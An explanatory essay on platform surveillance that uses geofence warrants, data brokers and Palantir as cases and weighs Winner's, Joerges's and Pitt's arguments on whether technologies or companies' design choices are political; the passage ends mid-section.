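# Platform surveillance and the politics of technology companies' choices

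## What platform surveillance is and what the argument is about

Platform surveillance is the systematic collection and analysis of data about people through services or software that a company runs or supplies. Examples include a map app that logs where a phone has been and a program that lets a police analyst search several agencies' records at once. Companies decide what data these products collect, how long to keep it, and who can search it. People disagree about whether these decisions and the resulting tools are themselves political, or whether only the purposes for which people use the tools are. "Political" here means concerning who holds power or authority over whom, so a decision or tool can be political without favouring any party.

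In *Surveillance*, the sociologist David Lyon (2022) defines surveillance as "focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details" for the sake of influencing, managing, protecting or directing people. Because the definition includes protection, a health agency that tracks an epidemic also practises surveillance. The word need not be an accusation, though Lyon grants that it has often sounded like one since the mid-twentieth century. Surveillance differs from spying, which involves secrecy. "Monitoring" is closer in meaning, and some writers use the two words interchangeably, but those who prefer "surveillance" usually want to draw attention to power. A company can also carry out surveillance without any employee taking an interest in the person, by assembling a profile from purchases and clicks. The literature calls this "dataveillance".

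A platform, in the ordinary sense, is a digital service where people do things such as post, find passengers or sell apps under rules the company sets. *Platformisation* (Poell, Nieborg and van Dijck, 2019) describes how platforms' infrastructure, economics and rules have spread into one sector of life after another. Platform surveillance can be defined plainly as surveillance that runs through a platform, but *Platform Surveillance* (Murakami Wood and Monahan, 2019) gives the term a stronger meaning. It argues that platforms remake social relations as exchanges that have to pass through a company's technology and so yield data to exploit, until the platform sets the terms on which people, organisations and governments deal with each other. That may be right, but it is a claim about power, and including it in the definition would settle much of the dispute in advance. The plainer definition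 leaves the question open and also covers software that a company sells to a customer and never runs as a public service.

### Three forms, and the decisions in each

In the first form, a company watches its own users. Google's Location History is unusually well documented because the US Supreme Court described it in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). The service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres, and more than 500 million people had turned it on. Google prompted users to turn it on when they opened an account and again when they set up apps such as Maps. It warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. Once on, the service ran constantly, even if the user deleted the app that had started it.

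In the second form, a company sells or shares the data it holds. AT&T and Verizon sold access to their customers' location data, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court voted eight to one to back the communications regulator's attempt to fine them for it, as Karl Bode wrote on Techdirt's *location data* page. The entire business of data brokers is gathering personal data from many suppliers and reselling it.

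In the third form, a company supplies software that customers use to analyse their own data. Palantir, a data-analysis company, is the usual example. *The Emergence of the Shallow State and the Capturing of Twitter* (Duarte and Bastos, 2026), a fiercely critical article, describes how government agencies use Palantir's Foundry system to join social media data to police, homeland security and intelligence records. A single firm can take more than one of these roles. According to Resch's *Surveillance for Sale*, the FBI contracted in 2022 for thousands of licences to Babel Street's software for searching social media and other open sources, and two other federal agencies bought phone-location data from the same company.

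Whatever the form, someone has to settle the following:

- What to collect. For contact tracing during the Covid-19 pandemic, Google and Apple designed a tool that used Bluetooth signals between phones and collected no GPS positions, as Neumeyer (2025), in *Tech Companies Must Rethink Public Data Sharing in the DOGE Era*, recounts.
- How long to keep it. Starbucks' privacy notice covers customers' precise location and sets no specific limit on retention, an example from NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026).
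- What to link. Palantir offers a connector that brings data from Twitter (now X) into Foundry, where a customer can combine it with other records.
- Who may search it, and how. Google worked out a procedure with law enforcement that held back users' names until the third and last step.
- What the contract forbids. In 2016 Twitter barred developers from using its data for surveillance, after civil-liberties groups reported that some were marketing surveillance tools to police.
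- Whether to sell or share at all. During the pandemic Meta and Google made it their policy to refuse governments' requests for location data that identified individual users.

A company that watches its own users makes all of these decisions itself. A company that sells data gives up most of them, because the buyer then chooses how long to keep the data and what to join it to. The seller can restrict the buyer only through the contract, and the contract's effect depends on how much the seller does to enforce it. Neumeyer notes, for example, that later complaints alleged continued use of Twitter's data for surveillance. When a company supplies software, the customer picks the data and the targets, while the supplier decides which links the software can make, what the default settings are, what the licence prohibits and whether to take the customer on.

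### How commercial data reaches governments

Governments want much of the data that companies hold. Lyon (2023), in *Surveillance and the power of platforms*, calls platforms' relations with government agencies ambiguous and often tense. Data, or the means of analysing it, passes between companies and governments by three routes.

The first is legal demand. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, and the police had no suspect. They obtained a geofence warrant, an order to disclose which phones were inside a boundary drawn on a map, in this case a circle with a radius of 150 metres. Google first handed over an hour of anonymised location data for 19 users. Officers narrowed the list to nine, and Google supplied two hours of data on each, including where they went outside the circle. Officers then chose three, and Google gave their names. One was Okello Chatrie. Google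 received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that police carry out a search when they acquire such data, even if it covers only a couple of hours and comes from a technology company, so the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, applies. It left a lower court to decide whether this warrant made the search reasonable.

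The second route, which Resch traces, is purchase. Weather, dating and coupon apps ask for a phone's location, as do many games. Brokers pay the developers to embed code that passes the location on, sometimes when the app is not open. Location data also comes from the automated auctions that fill advertising slots. A request for bids may send the device's advertising ID and GPS coordinates to many bidders, and even those who lose the auction can collect the data. Aggregators then pool data from many suppliers. One of them, Gravy Analytics, owned Venntel, which sold location data to US Customs and Border Protection and to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

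FedScoop (2026) reported that the FBI's director, Kash Patel, testified under oath on 18 March 2026 that the bureau buys commercially available information. According to the Washington Times (2026), this reversed what his predecessor had told Congress in 2023. Senator Tom Cotton defended the purchases as fair game. In remarks carried by TechSpot, Senator Ron Wyden called them an end run around the Fourth Amendment and said they were especially dangerous now that agencies can use AI to search the information.

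No court appears to have squarely decided whether an agency needs a warrant to buy data that it would need a warrant to demand. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, think the reasoning in *Chatrie* should cover purchases, since the Court refused to treat ordinary use of a phone as consent to share data with the government. They dismiss as spurious ICE's argument that location data raises no constitutional problem when it is tied to an advertising ID and not to a phone number. How much data agencies buy is only partly public. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued its first report on the intelligence agencies' purchases in September 2026, and Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?*, wants Congress to require disclosure from federal law enforcement as well. European intelligence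 services also buy commercial data, and the think tank interface has urged their overseers to check regularly what the services use it for.

The third route is a contract for a product that lets an agency run searches. Sometimes the product comes with data, and sometimes the agency uses it on records it already has. Tim Cushing, on Techdirt's *locate x* page, relays a report by the news site 404 Media on a leaked list of tools available to ICE officials across the agency. The tools include location data harvested from smartphones, facial recognition apps and software for approaching people undercover online.

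How much choice a company has depends on whether an agency is demanding data, buying data or buying software. A company cannot simply ignore a valid warrant, but it can decide beforehand whether to hold data that a warrant could cover. A data broker can choose not to sell, and a software supplier can refuse a customer or set limits in the licence. One company's refusal may achieve less than it seems to, because an agency can often buy similar data from someone else. Neumeyer, who once worked on privacy policy at Meta, concedes that this is true of the Department of Homeland Security but maintains that the large platforms' decisions still reduce the risk of harm.

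### Three questions that people run together

An argument about any of these products tends to slide between three questions:

1. Is the tool itself political?
2. Does the company's decision about it have political consequences?
3. Is the company answerable for those consequences, and is it entitled to make the decision at all?

A change Google made in July 2025 shows how the answers can differ. Until then, Google had kept all Location History data in one central repository. It moved the data onto users' own devices and told the Supreme Court that it could no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. Someone who thinks a log of a phone's movements is only a log, equally useful for remembering a holiday and catching a robber, would answer no to the first question. But moving the log changed what the police could find out about everyone who had been near a given place, so the same person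 should answer yes to the second. Google had ended its part in the practice nearly a year before the Court ruled on it, and Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, gave this as a reason the Court should not have taken the case, NC Criminal Law reports.

The third question is still open. One can think that Google may arrange its own servers as it likes, or that no company should use engineering to remove an investigative power that judges supervise. A company can also be answerable for a choice it was not entitled to make. When platforms refused to release individuals' location data during the pandemic, Neumeyer recalls, some people in civil society accused them of usurping the government's authority. Someone could object to platforms making that decision while agreeing that the data should have stayed private.

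### The main positions

The value-neutrality thesis is the claim that only the uses of a technology, not the technology itself, can be morally or politically good or bad. Its opponents hold that a technology can be value-laden, meaning that its design or function carries a value regardless of what a particular user intends. The political theorist Langdon Winner went further for some cases, calling a technology inherently political if it requires, or is strongly compatible with, a particular arrangement of power.

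The same technology can be described in both ways. In *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) describe AI as amplifying the power of whoever uses it, as a defender of neutrality might. In the next paragraph, they describe it as something that, like the state, gives other people new powers over our lives.

The argument from effects belongs to the second question. According to this argument, a tool or a decision is political because it changes who has power over whom, whatever its maker intended. Someone can accept this about Google's servers and still think that a database has no politics of its own.

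On the third, the supplier's defence is that a company provides a tool and the customer alone is responsible for its use. Duarte and Bastos reject this defence for Palantir and Babel Street, which they say supply "the architecture that shapes enforcement outcomes". People also disagree about who is entitled to set limits. Some would leave that to legislatures and courts, and would have suppliers accept an "any lawful use" clause, which lets a government customer use a product for anything the law permits. Others think a company may, or must, set limits of its own, which was the issue in the AI company Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. A person can believe that tools are neutral and still reject the supplier's defence, for example by blaming a firm that sold a search program to a customer whose plans the firm knew.

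## What it means to call a technology political

The broad sense of "political", which is about power, is easy to confuse with the partisan sense, which is about favouring a party, a candidate or one side in an election. A mug with a party's logo on it is partisan but doesn't change anyone's power. A database that lets police look up where any driver was last Tuesday gives police considerably more power, and it works the same way whichever party is in office. When a company says its product is not political and a critic says it is, both may be right, because the company is denying a partisan lean and the critic is talking about power.

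Winner (1986), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, an essay first published in 1980, defines politics as "arrangements of power and authority in human associations", along with what people do within those arrangements. This definition covers factories and ships as well as parliaments. Winner knew that calling things political sounds odd. The obvious objection is that only people have politics, so blaming the hardware excuses the people behind it. Some social scientists concluded that only the social and economic system around a technology matters. Winner thought this a useful corrective to the idea that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society to fit. Taken literally, though, it implies that researchers who have identified the people behind a machine can learn nothing more from the machine itself.

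Winner thought a technology could be political in two ways. First, a particular design can settle an issue that a community could have settled differently. Second, a technology can be inherently political, so that a community that adopts it takes on a particular pattern of power, however engineers arrange the details.

### Designs that settle an issue

Winner's best-known example is some 200 low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, New York, many with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s, made them too low for twelve-foot buses, according to Winner deliberately. White families with cars could drive to Jones Beach, Moses's public park, while poor and black New Yorkers, who normally used public transport, found it harder to get there. Moses also vetoed a railway extension to the beach.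 Winner took the story from *The Power Broker*, Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses.

Nobody who drove over one of these bridges needed any view about race or class for buses to stay off the road below. People usually judge a tool by how others use it, Winner argued, and so they miss designs whose consequences are "logically and temporally prior to any of its professed uses". (The philosopher Joseph Pitt has used the same bridges to argue the opposite, that the values belonged to Moses and not to the concrete.)

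A second example comes from Cyrus McCormick II's reaper factory in Chicago, where he installed pneumatic moulding machines in the mid-1880s at an estimated cost of $500,000. The machines made worse castings than the old process at a higher cost, and the factory gave them up after three years. By then McCormick had used the machines, run by unskilled men, to get rid of the skilled workers who had organised the union.

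Winner worried that these two stories made the argument sound like a conspiracy theory, because each has a villain. His example of the mechanical tomato harvester does not. Researchers at the University of California developed the machine from the late 1940s on. It cuts the plants and shakes the fruit loose in a single pass, and plant breeders produced tougher, less tasty tomatoes that could survive the handling. The harvester saved growers roughly five to seven dollars a ton compared with hand-picking, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could justify buying one. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while the tonnage rose substantially. By the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Lawyers for a group of farm workers sued the university, arguing that it was spending tax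 money on research that helped a handful of private interests. The university replied that this reasoning would require it to stop all research with any potential practical application.

Two researchers who studied the controversy concluded that the harvester's developers did not want to concentrate the industry. Winner gives no comparison with crops that were still picked by hand, so some of the fall in the number of growers may have had other causes. Still, the machine's price could plausibly have reduced their number without anyone intending it. Winner also attributes mostly to neglect the buildings, buses and pavements that kept many disabled people out of public life until a movement in the 1970s drew attention to them.

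In cases like these, power can shift both when people decide whether to have a technology at all and when they decide on its features. Electronic sorters, which engineers added to the harvester after its basic form was complete, changed its effect on the balance of wealth and power in California farming. Winner also noted that after an organisation has decided to install a computer system, people can still fight over its programs and "modes of access". He thought the choice was widest when a technology was new, because money, equipment and habit soon fix the first choices in place. For that reason he compared technical innovations to laws that set a framework for generations.

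### Is the bridge story true?

The German sociologist Bernward Joerges had doubts about the story of the bridges. In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, Joerges (1999) found that it rests entirely on two conversations that Caro had. Sidney Shapiro, one of Moses's engineers, said that Moses had told him to build the bridges too low for buses. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, remembered noticing a low bridge, buying a yardstick and measuring eleven feet at the kerb, from which he concluded what "the old son of a gun had done". Koppelman told Caro this almost half a century after Moses began the parkways.

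In Joerges's rival account, the bridges blocked vehicles that were not allowed on the parkways anyway. American parkways were scenic roads for pleasure driving, and they excluded trucks, buses and other commercial vehicles. He found one exception at the time, the road from Washington to Mount Vernon, where bus companies won access after a long fight. Nobody had to use a parkway to reach the beach, because Long Island also had a railway from 1877 and a dense network of ordinary roads running beside and across the parkways. American engineers who wrote to Joerges added that higher bridges would have cost a great deal more.

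In the same issue, Woolgar and Cooper (1999), in *Do artefacts have ambivalence?*, printed a bus timetable. Berry (2015), writing on a mailing list for historians of computing, quotes their remark that they had thought of publishing it by itself, as "the shortest definitive refutation ever published". Yet they called the story an urban legend whose truth nobody can finally settle. Joerges (1999), in *Scams Cannot be Busted*, replied that urban legends have no known author and hardly ever a document behind them, whereas this story has both. The timetable is weaker evidence than the joke suggests, because it can show that buses reach Jones Beach but not why an engineer in the 1920s drew a bridge at a particular height.

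Measurements have since partly restored the argument. Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell, had long doubted the story. He recorded the clearances of the 20 original bridges, viaducts and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway and of 20 on other parkways of the period. Moses's were substantially lower. History News Network's *Fact Check*, an excerpt from a Washington Post article, quotes Campanella as concluding that Shapiro appears to have been right. It also quotes Kenneth Jackson, a historian at Columbia, who says that Caro is wrong because the landscape architect in charge of the bridges attributed their height to cost, and because people could always get to the beach by train and bus. In Newsday's *Biden plan engenders debate over infrastructure and racism*, Campanella says that Moses was trying to reproduce the scenic parkways of Westchester County, so the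 parkways with higher bridges included the ones he was imitating.

Campanella's measurements count against Joerges's claim that Moses acted no differently on Long Island from other parks commissioners. Most likely, Moses's bridges were unusually low, and a ban kept buses off the road regardless of their height. Low bridges also cost less to build, which could explain why he chose them. The only direct evidence of his motive is one engineer's recollection, which the measurements make more believable but do not confirm.

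Winner (2020) still tells the story in the preface to a new edition of *The whale and the reactor*, but puts the bridges over the Long Island Expressway, a different road that Moses built alongside the parkways. Joerges had compared the story's retellings to a game of Chinese whispers. Winner adds that, whatever readers think of the bridges, the example can lead them to look for others.

### What survives without the bridges

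If the bridge story is false, Winner loses his clearest case of a person building a social aim into a physical thing. Joerges thinks it was his only plausible one. McCormick's machines come close, but the aim was McCormick's in buying them, and nothing suggests that their designers cared about the union. The harvester example is unaffected, because Winner never claimed that anyone intended its effects. What he wrote about inherently political technologies is unaffected too. James Sumner, a historian in the mailing-list discussion that Berry joined, points out that only three paragraphs of the essay concern the bridges. He finds the argument about nuclear power stronger, and suspects that classes keep returning to the bridges because the claim that "there are racist bridges" is so startling.

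Joerges has a more serious objection, which would stand even if Moses had admitted a discriminatory intent. He denies that the power of a built thing lies in its form at all. He argues that its definite effects come from authorisation, meaning the recognised rights of some people to use or control it and to keep others out. The ban on buses, rather than the low bridges, kept them off the parkway.

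Much of this applies to surveillance. The same police database gives power to different people depending on who has the right to search it. But Google's transfer of Location History to users' own phones is a counter-example, because the system's design made the difference. A judge can still authorise a geofence warrant for that data, yet the warrant no longer gets the police anything from Google. Access rights and design are also hard to separate in software, because engineers write many of those rights into the program itself.

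### Inherently political technologies

The harvester could have been cheaper or smaller, and the bridges could have been higher. Some writers hold that certain technologies allow no such choice, and that adopting them means adopting a form of political life. Friedrich Engels argued this against the anarchists in 1872. He said that even if workers owned the cotton mills after a revolution, they would still have to keep the hours the steam engine required and obey whoever coordinated the work, or production would stop. He thought the same of railways and ships at sea.

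Winner found that such arguments vary in strength. In the stronger version, a technology *requires* certain social conditions, as a car requires wheels. He meant practical necessity. A ship whose crew votes on every order is logically possible, but Plato thought it could not sail. In the weaker version, a technology is only *strongly compatible* with certain social relationships. Advocates of solar power, for example, say that it suits a democratic, egalitarian society because people can build it in small units and manage it locally, but they don't claim that it requires such a society.

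The arguments also differ over where the conditions hold. Internal conditions belong to the running of the technology itself, as with Engels's discipline inside the mill. External conditions belong to the society around it. Examples from the essay fill all four combinations:

| | Internal: how people run the technology | External: the society around it |
|---|---|---|
| **Requires** | An atom bomb needs a strict, closed chain of command | Safe reliance on nuclear power may be possible only in a totalitarian state (the environmentalist Denis Hayes's claim) |
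| **Strongly compatible with** | Large railways suit a hierarchy of professional managers | Solar power suits local self-government |

Winner had no doubt that the atomic bomb is so lethal that it must be centrally controlled, whatever sort of government owns it, and that democracies must stop that style of command from spreading into the rest of public life. He was less sure about railways. The business historian Alfred Chandler had argued that they required managerial hierarchies, while others pointed to self-managing assembly teams in Swedish car plants and worker-run factories in Yugoslavia. Winner thought the evidence showed that such systems were highly compatible with hierarchy, but he left open whether they required it. The question is hard to settle partly because people who already run a hierarchy find it convenient to call it necessary, and then dismiss any appeal to justice or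 liberty as impractical.

His most useful case for thinking about data is plutonium. Reactors produce it, and the industry had proposed to recycle it as fuel, which thieves could then steal. To prevent theft, a government might impose background checks, informers and wiretaps on nuclear workers and even ordinary citizens. If some plutonium went missing, the legal scholar Russell Ayres wrote, the case for turning the country upside down to get it back would be overwhelming. Nobody designs plutonium to weaken civil liberties, and it does not strictly force a government to do anything, but once it exists, the arguments for emergency powers become very hard to resist.

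### Boas on the internet

In the 1990s and early 2000s, many American politicians and commentators thought the internet was an inherently political technology that would undermine authoritarian governments. The political scientist Taylor Boas disagreed in *Weaving the authoritarian web* (2004), citing China and Saudi Arabia, which were both encouraging the internet's growth while controlling its use by technical and institutional means. In a passage that Fernandez posted to the historians' mailing list, Boas calls the internet a tool with "no inherent political logic", whose political impact depends largely on who controls it and how they seek to use it. According to the Carnegie Endowment's summary (2003) of an earlier book by Boas and Shanthi Kalathil, some uses of the internet challenge authoritarian governments and others reinforce them, especially where the state has been in charge of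 the internet's development from the start.

Boas's explanation does not quite support the value-neutrality thesis, although this claim sounds like it. He accepts that the early internet was hard to control because of features its designers had put in, but he argues that nothing guaranteed those features would last as the network spread. Governments that wanted control could build their part of the network differently, and the Chinese and Saudi governments did. That is a strong reason to deny that the internet is inherently democratic. It also fairly describes people settling a political issue by design, which is the other half of Winner's argument.

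### Which sort of case is a surveillance system?

*Picturing algorithmic surveillance* (Introna and Wood, 2004) was an early test of Winner's approach on facial recognition, software that compares faces on video with stored images. Its abstract claims that "seemingly mundane design decisions" in such systems can have important political consequences. Someone has to decide, for instance, how close a resemblance must be before the system reports a match. Loosening that setting catches more of the people officers want but also sends them after more innocent people. The person flagged has no say in the setting and will probably never learn what it was. The paper also notes that the usual criticisms appeal to privacy, a notion that fits automated systems less and less well. Power seems the better word here, since a person wrongly matched would have a grievance even if the camera had recorded nothing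 private.

Facial recognition is therefore a flexible design, as are most parts of a surveillance system. A supplier can store data for less time, log every search or keep one agency's records separate from another's. Google and Apple's contact-tracing tool showed that even tracking an epidemic does not require a central map of people's movements.

A central store of identifiable records is a harder case. It does not require an overbearing government, but it is strongly compatible with one, and the plutonium argument fits it well. Google kept its log of phone locations for its own services and its users' convenience. Once the log existed, detectives with unsolved robberies had an excellent reason to ask for it, and geofence warrants rose steeply. Google could still dismantle the log, though, which nobody can do with plutonium in any comparable sense. Winner thought that one system could have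 both flexible and inflexible parts. In a surveillance system, the rules of access are flexible, but whoever controls a central store of readable records can search it, and the only sure way to prevent that is not to have the store.

In *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?*, Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) doubt that bridges are a good model for software. Moses's bridges could exclude people consistently only because they stayed put. Longo and Coeckelbergh draw on the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who compared the world of made things to a table, which both joins and separates the people sitting around it. Social media algorithms provide no such fixed object. A machine-learning system adjusts its model as data comes in, so each user's response to TikTok's For You page changes what the page shows next. On this view, such a system is never finished, and its politics is a continuing process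 between company, user and data.

They grant that platforms have durable parts, such as moderation policies and affordances (what a design makes easy, hard, possible or impossible for a given user). They cite a useful scale for these from the sociologist Jenny Davis. A design may demand or refuse an action, or more mildly request, encourage, discourage or allow it. A low bridge refuses buses and allows cars. Google's warning to Android users encouraged them to turn Location History on but did not demand it.

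Longo and Coeckelbergh maintain that the large political effects of social media come less from these durable parts than from constant recalibration. Their argument is philosophical, and they offer no measurements to support the comparison. It seems doubtful for surveillance products, because retention periods and search permissions can stay the same for years and largely determine what a police officer can find out. Recalibration does make a system harder to check. Koppelman could measure a bridge with a yardstick decades after Moses built it, and Campanella could do it again in 2017, but nobody can measure last spring's version of a ranking or matching model unless the company kept a copy. A company that keeps adjusting its model also retains control over how it works, whereas Moses had no further say over a bridge once it was built.

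### If everything is political

*Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), a paper about attacks that fool machine-learning systems, opens its introduction with the sentence "All technological work has some political dimension." It goes on to tell the story of the bridges, and cites Woolgar and Cooper alongside Winner for it. The opening sentence invites an obvious objection:

1. A technology is political if it affects the power that people have over one another.
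2. Every technology does this to some extent.
3. So every technology is political.
4. A word that applies to every technology cannot help anyone decide which ones need political attention.

Winner's definition of politics is open to the objection that it is too broad. It includes activities within arrangements of power, and it is hard to think of much that people do outside them. By 2020 he had conceded that his "once bizarre heresy" had become "a weary truism".

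The fourth step is too quick, because a property that everything has can still vary in degree. Every object has mass, but weighing things is still useful. A defender of the broad sense can say that technologies are political to very different degrees, and that the interesting question is how much. This answers the objection as it stands, but most critics need a narrower sense of the word. When they call a surveillance product political, they generally mean that the company's decision about it is not a private matter and that others are entitled to argue about it.

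One possibility is to apply it to choices instead of things, and to call a choice political when it meets three conditions:

1. It shifts power. Some people end up with more control over others, or less, than they would have had under a realistic alternative.
2. It could have gone otherwise. Whoever made it had another workable option.
3. It is reasonably contested. People object, or would object if they knew, for reasons that do not depend on a mistake of fact or a wish to wrong somebody.

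All three conditions are necessary. A company could have chosen a different colour for its logo, and some people may dislike the one it chose, but the choice gives nobody power. A camera's inability to see through walls makes a difference to the police, but no one chose it. A householder chooses to put a lock on the front door, and it takes power from burglars, but nobody else has a complaint about it.

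Without the words "if they knew" in the third condition, stairs and kerbs would have become political only when disabled people organised against them, and a data broker could keep its business from counting as political by keeping it secret. But those words also loosen the condition, which brings back some of the triviality. The word "reasonably" can be abused to narrow the condition, since anyone who thinks a product is harmless will be tempted to call its opponents unreasonable. The test will not settle a bitter argument, but people can use it to identify which point they disagree on.

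The test works fairly well on Winner's examples. The university's decision to develop the harvester counts as political because the university could have spent public money on other research and farm workers had good grounds to complain. The atom bomb leaves no choice about the chain of command, so the political choice is whether to build the bomb. If a rule already kept buses off the Long Island parkways, the height of the bridges shifted little power, and the political choices under this test were the rule and Moses's veto of the railway.

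#### A spam filter

An ordinary spam filter fails the third condition, because hardly anyone reasonably objects to losing messages from people who are trying to steal their passwords. An email provider that diverts fraudulent and bulk advertising mail does take some power from the senders and gain some control over what its customers read, and it could have set the filter differently or left the sorting to its customers. But the test is right to exclude the filter, since a test that included it would count nearly everything as political.

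Filtering spam is not political in general, but a particular filtering rule can be, depending on what it catches. Suppose a filter sends one party's fundraising emails to the junk folder more often than another's because of how recipients treated similar messages in the past. The provider may not have intended this, but it could change the rule, so keeping it is a political choice, and the disadvantaged party would have a reasonable complaint.

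#### End-to-end encryption by default

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's device so that only the recipient's device can unscramble it. The company that carries the message therefore cannot read it or hand its contents to the police. If the company makes encryption the default, everyone gets it, including people who have never heard of it, but if users have to turn it on in a menu, the company can still read the messages of anyone who doesn't.

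Default encryption meets all three conditions. It takes power from the company and from investigators, even those with a valid warrant, and gives it to users, some of whom are criminals. The company could have kept the keys or left encryption off until a user asked for it. Both sides also have serious reasons. Investigators lose access to evidence, while defenders want to protect messages from thieves, abusive governments and the company's own staff. The choice is political even though the engineers who describe encryption as simply good security may be right. Leaving messages readable would also be political, because it meets the same conditions. Calling the choice political does not imply that the company chose badly.

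#### A network of number-plate readers

A number-plate reader photographs passing cars, and software turns each plate into text with a time and a place. One camera that checks plates against a list of stolen cars and immediately deletes the rest does little more than an officer with a notebook could. Power shifts when an operator stores every plate and links many cameras, because anyone with access can then work out where a driver has been, even one nobody suspected at the time.

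Operators of license plate camera networks, including those that use cameras from the American company Flock, have many alternatives. They can delete records after a day or keep them for a year, and they can require a case number for each search. People can also reasonably disagree about the network, because it can help find a kidnapper's car but can also show who parked outside a clinic or a mosque. The network is therefore political, but some choices within it are more political than others. The type of lens hardly affects anyone's power, while how long operators keep the plate records of people who are not on any watchlist matters a great deal. The setting that lets other agencies search may matter even more, because it adds one town's records to a much larger record of where people go.

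## The claim that technology is value-neutral

Many engineers and much of the public take the value-neutrality thesis for granted. *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) collects some everyday versions of it. The linguist Noam Chomsky reportedly said that a hammer doesn't care whether someone builds a house with it or crushes a skull. The mathematician Hannah Fry pointed out that GPS began as a way to launch nuclear missiles and now helps people deliver pizzas. The science writer Philip Ball argues in *The dangerous myth of 'neutral' technology* that even researchers who would not openly call technology neutral imply it when they talk of "dual use". Most philosophers of technology reject the thesis, but Miller (2021), in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, thinks they have never properly answered its most thorough defender, Joseph Pitt.

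The fact that a hammer has two uses is weak evidence that every technology is value-neutral. Two arguments are meant to cover all technologies, one based on what users intend and the other on what a value is.

### The argument from users' intentions

The philosopher David Morrow rejects neutrality but first gives it a careful defence. Morrow (2013), in *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things*, defines the thesis by consequences. An invention can do more harm than good only if its users have "vicious" preferences, such as wanting to hurt an innocent person, or act in ignorance. It can do more good than harm only if they have at least minimally decent preferences, or if vicious users don't know what they are doing. The argument for this runs as follows:

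1. An invention changes nothing until someone uses it, or until other people react to the chance that someone will.
2. Anyone who uses it is trying to bring about some effect, which will be good or bad on balance.
3. A user who knowingly brings about a bad effect has vicious preferences, and one who knowingly brings about a good effect has decent ones.
4. When users do not know how the effect will turn out, their ignorance accounts for the result.
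5. None of this depends on what the invention is, so for every technology the credit or blame belongs to the users.

This definition fits many cases. Less than ten years after the Wright brothers first flew, Italians were using aeroplanes to kill people in a war with Turkey, and hardly anyone blames the early aviators. The people who made and took the anti-nausea drug thalidomide may have meant well, and the damage came from what they didn't know. Morrow grants that even the Nazi gas chambers might count as neutral on this definition, because nobody would have built them without wanting to murder people. That conclusion sounds monstrous, but a defender can reply that the thesis leaves all the blame with the murderers.

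### Pitt's argument

Pitt, a philosopher at Virginia Tech, doubts that it even makes sense to look for a value in an object. His chapter in *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts* (2014) takes its title from a National Rifle Association bumper sticker, "Guns don't kill, people kill". In Miller's reconstruction, the argument has two premises:

1. If artefacts embody values in any sense worth mentioning, people must be able to identify those values empirically from the artefacts.
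2. People cannot do this.
3. So artefacts either embody no values at all or embody them only trivially.

To support the claim that nobody can identify the values, Pitt imagines a blueprint for one of the Long Island overpasses that Winner wrote about. Someone can point to the arrow that gives the clearance, but that is only a number, as is the depth of the roadbed, and Pitt asks what makes one a value and not the other. In the finished bridge, he can see only bricks, stones and pavement. "But where are the values – do they have colors?" he asks. "How much do they weigh?"

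Pitt's definition of value also supports the neutrality claim. He defines a value as a person's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates that person to act. Concrete cannot endorse anything, so it cannot have values in this sense. Pitt admits that this comes close to winning the argument by definition, which he calls cheating, and several critics say that he does exactly that. Heyndels adds that the definition confuses a value, such as fairness, with a person's act of endorsing it.

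A different argument is stronger, and Pitt says he defends it more seriously. Every artefact results from many decisions by many people, and each decision reflects some value. Costa and Andrade (2024), in *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts*, call this the "too many values" argument. Pitt's example is his university's football stadium. It may mean prestige to the university's president, a route to a professional career to the players, and a distraction from education to some of the staff. Picking one of these as *the* value of the stadium seems arbitrary, and if the stadium embodies all of them, saying that it embodies values is uninformative. The same reasoning applies to a police database. An engineer wanted it to run fast, a sales team wanted renewals, and a sheriff wanted to find missing children.

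Finally, Pitt suspects that people who ascribe values to machines are looking for something to blame other than themselves. He argues that someone chose to fire the gun, and "You can't blame the machine." Miller answers that people can also escape blame by claiming that technology is neutral, as an arms dealer can by calling a weapon a neutral tool.

How much critics must prove depends on how strong the neutrality thesis is. Heyndels interprets it strongly, as the claim that artefacts *cannot* embody moral values. A single hypothetical counterexample would refute that claim, so critics could use the story of Moses's bridges even if it is false. In a weaker version, artefacts do embody values, but these always conflict and cancel out. Heyndels doubts that anyone can add and subtract values this way, or that they would cancel every time.

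### Must anyone be able to detect the values?

Miller thinks Pitt has confused whether a technology embodies a value with whether anyone can tell that it does. Many cities divide their benches with high bars that stop homeless people from lying down, and people use these benches for years without realising this. Miller argues that such designs work partly because people overlook their effect, since they might have opposed an open ban. He also imagines a blind woman who loves archery and collects souvenirs of great archers. An archer can embody the excellence she admires even if she can't recognise it.

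Heyndels agrees with Miller that technology can be value-laden but finds these examples beside the point. A blind fan might well recognise a good archer from how the archer talks or handles a bow. In any case, Pitt only needs *somebody* to be able to identify the value. A programmer could tell from X's source code whether the site boosts its owner's posts, even though someone who can't program could not. To refute the premise, Miller would need a value that nobody could identify, and he doesn't offer one.

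Heyndels seems right, and critics of surveillance shouldn't rely on Miller's argument. A town council choosing between two camera systems can't act on a value that no one could ever detect. Critics would do better to accept that embedded values must be detectable, and then show how to detect them.

### Finding values in what a thing is for

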